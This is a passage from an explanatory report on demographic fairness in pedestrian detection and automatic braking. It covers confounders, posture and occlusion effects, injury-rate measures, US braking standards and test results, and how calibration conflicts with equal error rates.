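AP(*e*) is the average precision for all pedestrians in condition *e*, and P(*e* | *a*) is the share of group *a* in that condition. The sum is the score the group would get if only this condition affected detection. If the sum differs widely between groups, the condition is a likely confounder. The researchers then compare the groups within each condition, for example only at night, to see whether the gap shrinks.

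Another test of the method used neighbourhood income instead of skin tone. It divided BDD100K images from New York into three equal groups by the median income of the area where each was taken. A detector's average precision for pedestrians was 38.6 in the poorest areas, 37.3 in the middle group and 29.7 in the richest. For cars, however, the detector did best in the richest areas.

Partly hidden pedestrians were the most likely explanation for the detector's lower score in the richest areas, but they would account for only about 3 points of the 9-point gap. Objects or other people partly hid 48.6 per cent of pedestrians in the poorest areas and 61.9 per cent in the richest. The detector's average precision was 20.5 for partly hidden pedestrians and 43.4 for the rest. Weighting these two figures by the share of pedestrians in each group gives a proxy score of 32.3 for the poorest areas and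 29.2 for the richest. Among pedestrians in full view, the detector still scored 44.7 in the poorest areas and 37.8 in the richest.

Adjusting for size in the image halved the differences between areas for cars but increased them for pedestrians, and most of the pedestrian gap remains unexplained. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can test only recorded conditions, and that they tested these one at a time.

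Li and colleagues found that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the people detectors miss also tend to have small boxes. Size should not be adjusted for as a confounder here, because being small, unlike being out at night, is part of being a child.

Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of people who look tall in an image and 40 per cent of people who look short. If 80 per cent of children and 10 per cent of adults look short, the detector will miss 34 per cent of children and 13 per cent of adults. Adjusting for apparent height removes the gap between children and adults, but a car with this detector will still miss 340 of every 1,000 children it meets.

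Matching people by their size in pixels also hides a difference in distance. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Matching by pixels pairs the two, although the car has 10 metres less in which to stop for the child. To compare risk, researchers should measure how often detectors miss children and adults at the same distance.

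The same condition, such as being hidden behind a parked car, can be a confounder for one group and part of the risk for another. If darker-skinned people stand behind parked cars more often in one set of images, that is probably an accident of the data. Parked cars hide children because children are short, so this is part of children's risk on real streets too. Busy pavements in rich neighbourhoods could be either. If the pavements are always that crowded, crowding is part of the risk for people who walk there, because it makes them harder to detect.

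### Posture and hidden legs

Newer work looks at the way people stand and which parts of their bodies are in view. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used European street images in which annotators had marked 17 points on each person's body, such as the knees and elbows. Software could work out each pedestrian's posture from these points, so the researchers didn't have to label it by hand. A person counted as standing with legs together if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close to parallel or crossed near the feet. Elbows counted as bent if at least one was bent by 90 degrees or more.

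The table gives the average increase in the miss rate across eight detectors, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Comparison | Increase in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 |
| Side view, compared with back view | 6.3 |
| Side view, compared with front view | 3.0 |
| A point on the head hidden | 4.7 |
| A point on the upper body hidden | 12.2 |
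| A point on the lower body hidden | 21.1 |

Hidden hips, knees and ankles have by far the largest effect on whether a detector misses a pedestrian. Parked cars and other low, wide obstacles hide these parts of the body. People crossing the road are also usually side-on to an approaching car. A child who steps out between two parked cars is therefore especially hard to detect, being half hidden and seen from the side.

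With about 195,000 people in the data, even a trivial difference will pass a test of statistical significance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference between two miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, regardless of the number of people:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect of posture was 0.16 for legs and 0.12 for elbows, compared with about 0.55 for a hidden knee or ankle. The posture effects are real but modest, and they persisted among the people who looked largest in the images, where the average gaps differed by less than 1.5 points from those for everyone.

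About three-quarters of the people in this dataset had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. A shortage of training examples can't explain this unless the training images were very different from the dataset. The result casts doubt on a common explanation of unequal detection, that detectors do badly on people who are rare in the training images.

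Posture matters for group fairness only if groups differ in how they stand and move. Even if one group stood with legs together 20 percentage points more often than another, the 6.8-point penalty would raise its miss rate by only about 1.4 points. Posture could contribute to the night-time gap between women and men, but its effect is much too small to explain the gap between children and adults.

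The newer detectors in the study were not necessarily better. The large version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025, missed 18.9 per cent of pedestrians at the 0.25 threshold. Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained specifically on pedestrians, missed 5.6 per cent. A hidden knee raised YOLOv12's miss rate by about 34 percentage points and Cascade R-CNN's by about 7.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues then trained the small version of YOLOv12 further on pedestrians, and report that this reduced most of the biases. Their detailed figures are more mixed. At the 0.25 threshold, the penalty for a hidden ankle fell from about 33 points to 21, but the gap between side and back views rose from 3.7 points to 7.9. The overall miss rate at that threshold also rose, from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent. An engineer who retrains a detector to close one gap should check whether another has widened.

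*Fair-Ped* (2025), by Khoshkdahan, Kjär and Flohr, proposes using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to test pedestrian detectors by people's visible attributes. If such software can label people reliably, researchers will be able to study far more than the 591 children in Li and colleagues' images. They would first need to check that it labels every group equally well, because its mistakes could create a false gap in detection between groups or hide a real one.

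### Body size, fog and wheelchairs

Pathiraja and colleagues combined photographs with CARLA, a driving simulator, because photographs can't show whether a detector would still find the same person with a different body or in different weather. In CARLA, they could change a pedestrian's skin tone, gender or body size without changing the rest of the scene, add fog or darkness, and vary the distance to the car. This controls for confounders more directly than adjusting for them afterwards, although simulated skin and fog may not affect a camera exactly as real skin and fog do.

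They tested DETR, a detector built on the transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every part of an image to every other part. They thought it might recognise a person as a whole and rely less on patches of exposed skin. For photographs they used FACET, which has 50,000 labelled people and a scale of ten skin tones instead of Wilson and colleagues' two groups. They found that skin tone and body size both affected detection, but the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene. Fog density and distance to the pedestrian also made a difference.

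Pathiraja and colleagues also argue that miss rates leave out how sure the detector is. They add a measure of the average confidence of correct detections,

ATPC = (1 / N) × Σ p,

where *N* is the number of correct detections and *p* the confidence score of each. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of each of two groups at a threshold of 0.5, but its correct detections have an average confidence of 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other. The miss rates are equal, yet a small rise in the threshold, or a little fog, would probably cost the second group many more detections. Low confidence can also make a car's behaviour erratic. Before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle's software classified the victim first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and changed its forecast of her path each time.

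None of these studies gives a miss rate for wheelchair users. Their labels cover age, gender, skin tone, neighbourhood income, posture and body size, but not disability. Li and colleagues name disability as an attribute that future datasets should include. Until datasets include it, it will be hard to use detection data to test disability organisations' argument that developers treat disabled people as "edge cases".

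Sample size is one obstacle. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, researchers would need about 1,200 wheelchair users to measure a detector's miss rate for them to within 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues found only about 600 children among more than 20,000 people, and wheelchair users are much rarer than children on most streets. Researchers would probably have to seek out wheelchair users to film, or simulate them.

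The standard measurements also work poorly for wheelchair users. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' rule for legs would put most seated people, whose knees are bent, in the same category as people who are walking. It is also unclear whether a person's box should include their wheelchair. Suppose an annotator's box includes the wheelchair and is 100 pixels wide and 130 tall, while the detector's box covers only the person and is 60 wide and 120 tall. The IoU is 0.55, so the loose test would count the person as found and the strict test would count them as missed. Annotators would have to agree on what the box includes before anyone could compare wheelchair users' miss rate with that of other pedestrians.

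## Equal injury rates and the role of exposure

A detector that missed everyone equally often could still leave one group with more injuries than another, because people differ in how much they walk and where. Demographic parity for injury judges the outcome directly. It requires the same expected injury in every group:

E[H | A = 0] = E[H | A = 1].

Here *H* is the harm a person suffers over a stated period, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and *A* is the person's group. Ten injuries of 0.1 count as much as one injury of 1, so a group with many bruises and a group with a few deaths can have the same average. An auditor who objects to that can test deaths and serious injuries separately. The criterion also permits levelling down, since injuring more people in the safer group would satisfy it.

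### Per resident, per hour or per encounter

To compare injury rates, an auditor has to choose a denominator, and that choice can decide which group comes out worse off.

In a hypothetical case, two groups of 100,000 people both meet automated cars that fail in 5 per cent of dangerous encounters, meaning those in which someone gets hurt unless the car brakes or steers. For simplicity, the example assumes that every failure causes one injury and that all injuries are equally severe.

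| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours walked per person per year | 250 | 100 |
| Dangerous encounters per million hours walked | 100 | 200 |
| Injuries per 100 dangerous encounters | 5 | 5 |
| Injuries per million hours walked | 5 | 10 |
| Injuries per 100,000 residents per year | 125 | 100 |

The two groups have the same injury rate per dangerous encounter. However, group B suffers twice as many injuries per hour walked, while group A suffers a quarter more injuries per resident.

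Parity per dangerous encounter means that the system fails equally often for each group, which is the same as equal error rates. Parity per resident measures the burden on each community, but it makes a group look safe if fear keeps its members indoors. The hourly rate avoids both problems and comes closest to measuring how dangerous it is to go for a walk, which is what a pedestrian would want to know.

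Pedestrian death rates are hardest to calculate per mile walked. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, project that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025, 7 per cent fewer than in 2024. That is 2.03 deaths per billion miles driven, or 1.97 per 100,000 residents. The rate per 100,000 residents ranges from 0.62 in Rhode Island to 4.27 in New Mexico. They note that no good national data exist on miles walked. Without such data, nobody can say how much of New Mexico's higher rate comes from more walking and how much from more dangerous roads.

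Researchers often guess at exposure when they lack data on it. In 2024 the driver fled in 8.7 per cent of the crashes that killed a child under 16, down markedly from earlier years. Jackson and colleagues suggest that fewer children may be walking. Less walking would reduce the number of children killed, but it wouldn't by itself change the share of drivers who flee.

### The injury rate as a product

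The injury rate *R* is easier to analyse as a product of four factors:

R = E × q × f × s.

*E* is exposure, counted here as encounters with vehicles per million hours walked. *q* is the chance that an encounter needs intervention, and *f* is the chance that the system then fails. The last factor, *s*, is the chance of injury after a failure multiplied by its severity. In the example, both groups might have 100,000 encounters per million hours, while *q* is 0.1 per cent for group A and 0.2 per cent for group B. To bring B's hourly rate down to A's through better software alone, the maker would have to halve *f* from 5 to 2.5 per cent wherever B walks.

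American crash records show how much *s* can vary. Jackson and colleagues report that 1.1 per cent of pedestrian crashes with a turning vehicle were fatal, compared with 11.9 per cent when the vehicle wasn't turning and 56.7 per cent when the pedestrian was crossing an expressway. The setting with more crashes can also have a lower *s*. In 2024, 84 per cent of pedestrian crashes happened in urban areas, but 9.2 per cent of urban crashes were fatal, compared with 15.1 per cent of rural ones. Out of every 1,000 pedestrian crashes, about 77 were fatal urban crashes and 24 were fatal rural ones.

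### Who is responsible for the difference

The maker in the example could point out that its cars protect both groups equally well once they are in danger, and that it didn't put group B's homes beside a fast road. If a regulator demanded equal injuries per hour, the cheapest way to comply might be to stop serving B's streets. That would leave B with human drivers, who may be less safe.

But the number of dangerous encounters depends partly on the car. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.8 g. At 17 mph it stops in about 7.5 metres. At 25 mph it needs about 13.5 metres and hits the child. The maker's choice of speed therefore changes *q*, apart from any failure. The choice of bodywork changes *s*. Jackson and colleagues cite research linking tall, blunt front ends to a 43.6 per cent higher risk of death for pedestrians than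 low, sloped ones.

The argument for holding the city responsible is that group B's road was dangerous before automated cars arrived and will stay dangerous whoever drives on it. In 2024, 62.2 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happened where there was no pavement, and 63 per cent happened on arterial roads. But these shares can't show how many lives a pavement would save without counts of walkers. The city may also have inherited its road layout. Rebuilding takes years, while a company can lower its cars' speed on a given street with a software update.

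Some exposure is a matter of choice, and if adults knowingly take extra risks, the resulting difference in injury rates between groups may not be unjust. For example, in every age group except the over-75s, pedestrians who died were more likely than the drivers who hit them to have a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. This argument doesn't cover children on their way to school, or people who walk along a fast road because they can't afford a car. Even where it applies, it is a poor excuse for a company that could easily slow its cars near bars at closing time.

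The maker and the city should each be responsible for what they control. The maker controls the failure rate and the car's speed, and the city controls the crossings and pavements. A difference between groups in injuries per hour is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that the maker has treated anyone unfairly.

### From a missed image to a collision

The miss rates in detector studies are not values of *f*, because they describe single images and a car, as Brandão noted, takes many of the same person. Suppose a detector misses 26 per cent of children and 5.2 per cent of adults in single images, close to the lowest rates among the general-purpose detectors that Li and colleagues tested. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be

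- 0.26⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent for a child, and
- 0.052⁵ ≈ 0.00004 per cent for an adult.

The gap would shrink from about 21 percentage points to 0.12, but the ratio would grow from 5 to more than 3,000. If misses were fully correlated, so that anyone missed once was missed every time, the rates would stay at 26 and 5.2 per cent.

A detector's misses of the same child are partly correlated across images, because the same parked car or dark coat is there in each one. If 6 per cent of children are hidden in all five images and the detector's other misses are independent, the chance of missing a child in all five is 6.04 per cent, nearly all of it from the hidden children. Persistent misses therefore matter far more for a group's safety than occasional ones, and a study of separate photographs doesn't show which misses are which.

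Tracking software helps with the occasional misses. It links detections of the same moving object across successive images, and it can keep a person in the car's calculations when the detector misses them in a few images. It can't do this for a child who has just emerged from behind an SUV and has not yet been detected.

Other sensors help when their failures have different causes. Radar and lidar, for example, work in the dark. If a camera missed 26 per cent of children and a second sensor independently missed 10 per cent, together they would miss only 2.6 per cent. But an SUV can hide a child from all these sensors at once.

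Carmakers don't all rely on the same sensors. In a public comment to NHTSA, Honda said that the camera was its primary sensor for detecting pedestrians and that tests in the dark went beyond what current cameras could reliably do. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its rule on automatic braking, the agency replied that other combinations of sensors could handle these tests. The companies Owl AI and Teledyne argued for thermal imaging, which detects the infrared radiation that people emit.

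A different sensor can introduce its own differences in how well it detects each group. Porsche supported test dummies with moving legs because a walker's leg movements affect the radar signal. A wheelchair user's legs don't move like this, so a radar system that relied on these movements might recognise wheelchair users less easily.

### Tests of production cars

Track tests come closer to *f* because they measure whether the whole car stops. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four cars with low beams on at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing an unlit road at night. The cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs without slowing. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the test with newer versions of the same models, which avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs.

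| Car | Avoided | Hit after braking | Hit without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The 60 per cent figure is an average over four very different cars and would change with the choice of models. It also counts all collisions equally, even though the Malibu hit the dummy at 11 km/h in one run and at 35 km/h in another, and the faster collision had about ten times the energy.

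The three runs in which a car never reacted suggest that misses in successive images are strongly correlated. The dummy walked for more than two seconds before each impact, long enough for a camera taking ten images a second to capture it at least 20 times. Even if the software missed the dummy in 60 per cent of images, it would miss 20 in a row only about once in 27,000 runs if the misses were independent. Alternatively, the software might have detected the dummy, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

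High-visibility clothing made one car worse at avoiding the dummy. The Accord stopped for a dummy in reflective workwear in all five daytime runs but hit it at full speed in all five night runs. The Camry avoided it every time. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from a research institute funded by American insurers, describes similar tests of three 2023 models. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, and neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one.

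This resembles Liu's example of the motorcyclist whose helmet puts them at risk, except that here no one has programmed the choice. The people most affected are road workers and emergency crews, a group that an audit by age, sex and skin tone would miss. The Subaru and the Camry coped well, so carmakers can solve the problem.

Neither set of tests compared groups of people. AAA used a dummy the size of an average man, and IIHS used an adult-sized one for its clothing tests.

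### Darkness and age

On real roads, IIHS has found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. That affects some age groups more than others. These are the shares of pedestrian deaths in 2024 that happened at night, from Jackson and colleagues:

| Age | Deaths at night (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | 48.6 |
| 16–24 | 87.1 |
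| 25–34 | 87.7 |
| 35–44 | 87.3 |
| 45–54 | 84.1 |
| 55–64 | 79.3 |
| 65–74 | 72.6 |
| 75 and over | 50.0 |

A braking system might prevent no pedestrian deaths at night but half of those at other times. Deaths would then fall by about 26 per cent among children and 25 per cent among people over 75, but by only 6 per cent among people aged 25 to 34. Children could gain more than young adults even if the system missed children more often by day, because the two groups are on the road at different times.

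The shares don't show which age group is at greatest risk. Measuring that risk requires dividing the number of deaths in each group by the group's population or, better, by the hours its members spend walking.

### The US braking standard

The 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year, including those of people in vehicles. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out five pedestrian scenarios, and a car must avoid touching the test dummy in all of them.

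| Scenario | Dummy | Light | Car's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | Day and dark | 10–60 |
| Crossing quickly from the left | Adult | Day | 10–60 |
| Stepping out from in front of two parked cars | Child | Day | 10–50 |
| Standing in the road | Adult | Day and dark | 10–55 |
| Walking along the road | Adult | Day and dark | 10–65 |

The adult dummy represents an average-sized man and the child dummy a six- or seven-year-old. Their skin colour must fall within a range from very light to very dark. Several commenters, including the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, asked NHTSA to add a female dummy and to use the child dummy in every test. NHTSA replied that it knew of no specification for a small female dummy and lacked the research to use the child dummy more widely. It also wants further development work before adding dummies with wheelchairs or other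 mobility aids.

The agency left out a night test with a child because children rarely run out from behind parked cars after dark. That is a good reason to omit that scenario, but it doesn't explain why there is no night test with a child crossing an open road, when nearly half of the children killed as pedestrians die at night. IIHS told the agency there was no evidence that braking systems were tuned only to the male dummy, but a standard without a child test at night can't show whether they are.

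Carmakers don't have to comply with the standard yet. The deadline for most of them is 1 September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA announced a proposal to move it to 1 September 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the change is not final, and the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. An industry lawsuit against the standard is also pending. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

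NHTSA justifies the delay with early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But a car can have the system and still fail the tests. When the agency tested six 2023 models in the dark on low beams, four passed the crossing test and only one passed the test with a pedestrian walking along the road. AAA's results also support the agency's view of current systems, although the Camry's perfect score suggests that other carmakers could do better at 40 km/h with existing technology. If the delay slows improvement in how these systems perform in the dark, most of the harm will fall on people aged 16 to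 74, whose deaths are concentrated at night.

### How many injuries a comparison needs

Injury records for robotaxis would be the most direct test of parity, but a comparison needs many more injuries than the roughly four pedestrian crashes that Waymo's published figures imply. If two groups met robotaxis equally often and one was injured at twice the rate of the other, an auditor would need about 70 injuries in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At four crashes in 127 million miles, 70 injuries would take about 2.2 billion miles. If one group's rate were only 20 per cent higher, the auditor would need about 950 injuries.

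## Calibrated estimates of injury risk

Fleets may need years to collect enough injuries for a comparison between groups, but a car's software predicts danger many times a second, and an auditor can check some of those predictions much sooner. Calibration is the criterion for that check. A risk estimate is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every predicted risk r and every group a.

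Here *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, *R* is the predicted risk and *A* is the person's group. Suppose the software estimates that each of 500 children and 500 adults on the kerb has a 20 per cent chance of stepping into the road. If about 100 people in each group step out, the estimate is calibrated at 20 per cent.

A vehicle can use calibrated estimates of the chance that a person steps into the road and of the harm if the car hits them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm, so an estimate of harm that is 40 per cent too low for one group makes the estimate of that group's risk 40 per cent too low. Video shows within seconds whether a person stepped out. Estimates of harm take longer to verify because checking them requires data from crashes. Collision probabilities are even harder to check, because a car that predicts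 a collision brakes, and if braking prevents the collision, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome in every group. A severity model that predicts a 10 per cent risk of death when 20 per cent of both groups die would satisfy this definition but not the formula above. The weaker definition is enough for ranking people, but a planner that weighs risk against travel time needs the stronger one because it uses the predicted risk itself.

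Neither version guarantees a useful estimate. If 20 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults step out, software that gives every child 20 per cent and every adult 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated, yet it rates a child chasing a ball the same as a child sitting on a bench. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) therefore treats calibration by group as central but also calls for equal discriminative ability across groups, and shows that the two are compatible. The usual measure of this ability is the AUC, the chance that a random person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random person who doesn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

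### Deaths by age and impact speed

Suppose cars hit 600 pedestrians at the same speed, and 100 of them are older people. Of the 500 younger people, 35 die (7 per cent), and of the 100 older people, 25 die (25 per cent). In total, 60 of the 600 die, so a model that leaves out age gives everyone a 10 per cent risk. The model predicts the right total, but it predicts 15 too many deaths among younger people (50 instead of 35) and 15 too few among older people (10 instead of 25).

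These rates are invented but close to recent American estimates. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. For a vehicle of average front-end height and an average mix of men and women, their formula for the probability of death reduces to

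p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.28 + 0.123 × (speed − 42.79) + 0.030 × (age − 42.42),

with speed in km/h and age in years. It gives these probabilities of death, in per cent:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 17.7 | 28.2 | 45.4 |

At 52 km/h, the formula gives a risk of death of 7 per cent at age 30 and 24 per cent at age 75. The risk reaches 10 per cent at about 55 km/h for a 30-year-old and about 44 km/h for a 75-year-old, so the older person faces the same danger at an impact speed about 11 km/h lower.

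The effect of age on the risk of death is uncertain. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.087), and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each extra year of age runs from no increase in the odds of death to a 7 per cent increase. An increase of 7 per cent a year would multiply the odds by about 21 over 45 years. The evidence that age raises the risk of serious injury is stronger (p = 0.018). At 40 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of serious or fatal injury of 25 per cent at age 30 and 56 per cent at age 75.

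British data show a smaller gap in the same direction. In *Walking against traffic and pedestrian injuries in the United Kingdom*, 4.5 per cent of older casualties died, compared with 3.2 per cent of all 44,488 casualties. These figures cover all impact speeds, so they would understate the effect of age if cars tend to hit older people at lower speeds. Older people made up 10.9 per cent of the casualties, or about one in nine, compared with one in six in the example.

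A modeller can't simply extend the age effect to children. According to *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, the risk of death for children under ten hit by cars was 0.36 times that of adults in their twenties. This comparison doesn't hold speed constant either, and children may be hit more often on slow residential streets. Monfort and Mueller found no meaningful difference between men and women, but sex can matter for particular injuries. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, which measured collisions with small robots, estimates a 14.9 per cent chance of a broken shin at 1.5 metres a second. It warns that the estimate doesn't account for age or sex, although women under 40 have 1.68 times the fracture risk of men of the same age.

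Calibration also depends on the vehicles. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) found in *Safe speeds* that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury in German crashes reached 10 per cent at 29 km/h. In the American sample, the risk reached that level at 24 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller attribute the difference largely to taller vehicles. A severity model fitted to German crashes would therefore understate the danger to American pedestrians of every age.

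To correct the estimates for older people, the model has to use age or a proxy for it, such as gait. The German rule against weighing personal features makes this legally difficult, and a car can only guess a person's age from how they look. Suppose its software recognises 80 of the 100 older people but also labels 50 of the 500 younger people as older. If the mistakes are random, about 18 per cent of those it labels older will die and about 8 per cent of the rest. A model that uses these two figures is calibrated for the labels but not for the real age groups. The average estimate for older people rises from 10 to 16 per cent, but their true risk is 25 per cent.

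### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually fail equalized odds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this for scores. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
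- balance for the negative class, meaning that people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect, so that the available data show with certainty who will have the outcome, or if the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates).

A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of people who step out and *y* the average score of people who stay put. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

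(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* is 1 and *y* is 0). Suppose the base rates are 20 per cent for children and 5 per cent for adults, and people who step out have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. Children who stay put must then average 0.10 and adults who stay put 0.02. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, so allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict.

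Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a score is above a threshold. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct. The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) are the two error rates that equalized odds compares, which for a car are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. For any group with base rate *p*,

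FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, and that PPV is below 100 per cent, they can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. This explains much of the argument over COMPAS. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. With those base rates, equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

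Equal PPV is a different requirement from calibration. If one group's scores cluster just above the threshold and another's lie well above it, a calibrated score will have a lower PPV in the first group.

### Predicting who will step into the road

Chouldechova's identity applies to a car that brakes when its software predicts that someone on the kerb will step out. Suppose that, for both children and adults, half of the people predicted to step out do so (a PPV of 0.5), and the software misses a tenth of those who step out (an FNR of 0.1).

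| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| People on the kerb | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step out | 200 | 50 |
| Step out after a correct prediction | 180 | 45 |
| Step out without a prediction | 20 | 5 |
| Stay put | 800 | 950 |
| Stay put, but the car brakes | 180 | 45 |
| False-alarm rate | 22.5% | 4.7% |

In this example, the car is nearly five times as likely to brake unnecessarily for a child who stays on the kerb as for an adult who does. The base rates, 20 per cent for children and 5 per cent for adults, are made up, and real ones may be hard to estimate. For older pedestrians, *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* reports conflicting findings, with some studies describing them as more cautious and others as poorer judges of when to cross.

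An engineer who wanted equal false-alarm rates could raise the software's threshold for flagging children. If the PPV stayed at 0.5, cutting their false-alarm rate to 4.7 per cent would raise their FNR from 10 to 81 per cent, and the car would fail to anticipate 162 of the 200 children who step out, instead of 20. A higher threshold would normally improve the PPV, so the increase would be smaller, but more children would still step out unpredicted. The engineer could instead make the car brake for more adults, which would raise their false alarms from 45 to 214. This is levelling down, since passengers would stop more often and no child would be safer. Only a better predictor could equalise the rates without either drawback. If 83 per cent of its warnings about children were correct, it could keep their FNR at 10 per cent and match the adults' false-alarm rate.

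The higher false-alarm rate does children no wrong, so none of this is worth doing for their sake. A child who stays on the kerb loses nothing when a car slows down. Kleinberg and colleagues defend balance for the negative class by arguing that people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. That is a serious complaint from a defendant in jail, but a child has no reason to mind a higher score if it only makes cars drive more cautiously.

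Chouldechova's own analysis supports this. She considers a policy that gives people above a threshold a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

(long sentence − short sentence) × (difference in false positive rates).

If the longer sentence adds 100 days and the false positive rates are 22.5 and 4.7 per cent, the first group serves on average about 18 more days per person than the second. If being flagged brings no penalty, this difference is zero. Chouldechova limits her argument to cases where a high score brings a penalty, and notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help.

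The identity still holds for the car, but the error rate that must differ between groups can be the one that matters least to pedestrians. In the example, the software has the same PPV and the same FNR for children and adults, so its warnings are equally reliable in both groups, and the car is equally likely to anticipate a child or an adult who steps out. This satisfies equal opportunity and violates equalized odds only because the false-alarm rates differ.

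The argument depends on braking remaining harmless to the children. If a company's cars kept stopping near schools and the company withdrew them from those streets, families there would lose the service. If it instead made the software less sensitive to children, the false alarms would have led indirectly to missed detections. An auditor should therefore examine how a company responds to false alarms as well as how they are distributed.

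### When a high-risk rating costs a person protection

The conflict matters again when a high score takes protection away. This could happen if a planner's cost function gave less weight to someone predicted to die anyway. The clearest real example is intensive-care triage, where a patient with a high predicted risk of death may not get a ventilator.

In the United States, crisis standards of care are plans for allocating beds and ventilators when there aren't enough. Most rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a simple points score rather than an AI system. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so totals run from 0 to 24, and patients with the lowest totals go first. A false positive is a patient who would have survived with treatment but scores too high to get it.

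Two studies in 2021 tested the score in Black and white patients. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) used records of 95,549 patients, some admitted more than once, from 118 hospitals. Black patients accounted for about 15 per cent of admissions. The median score was 4 in both groups, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. Among patients with scores below 6, who have the highest priority in Pennsylvania's system, 2.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.8 per cent of white patients died.

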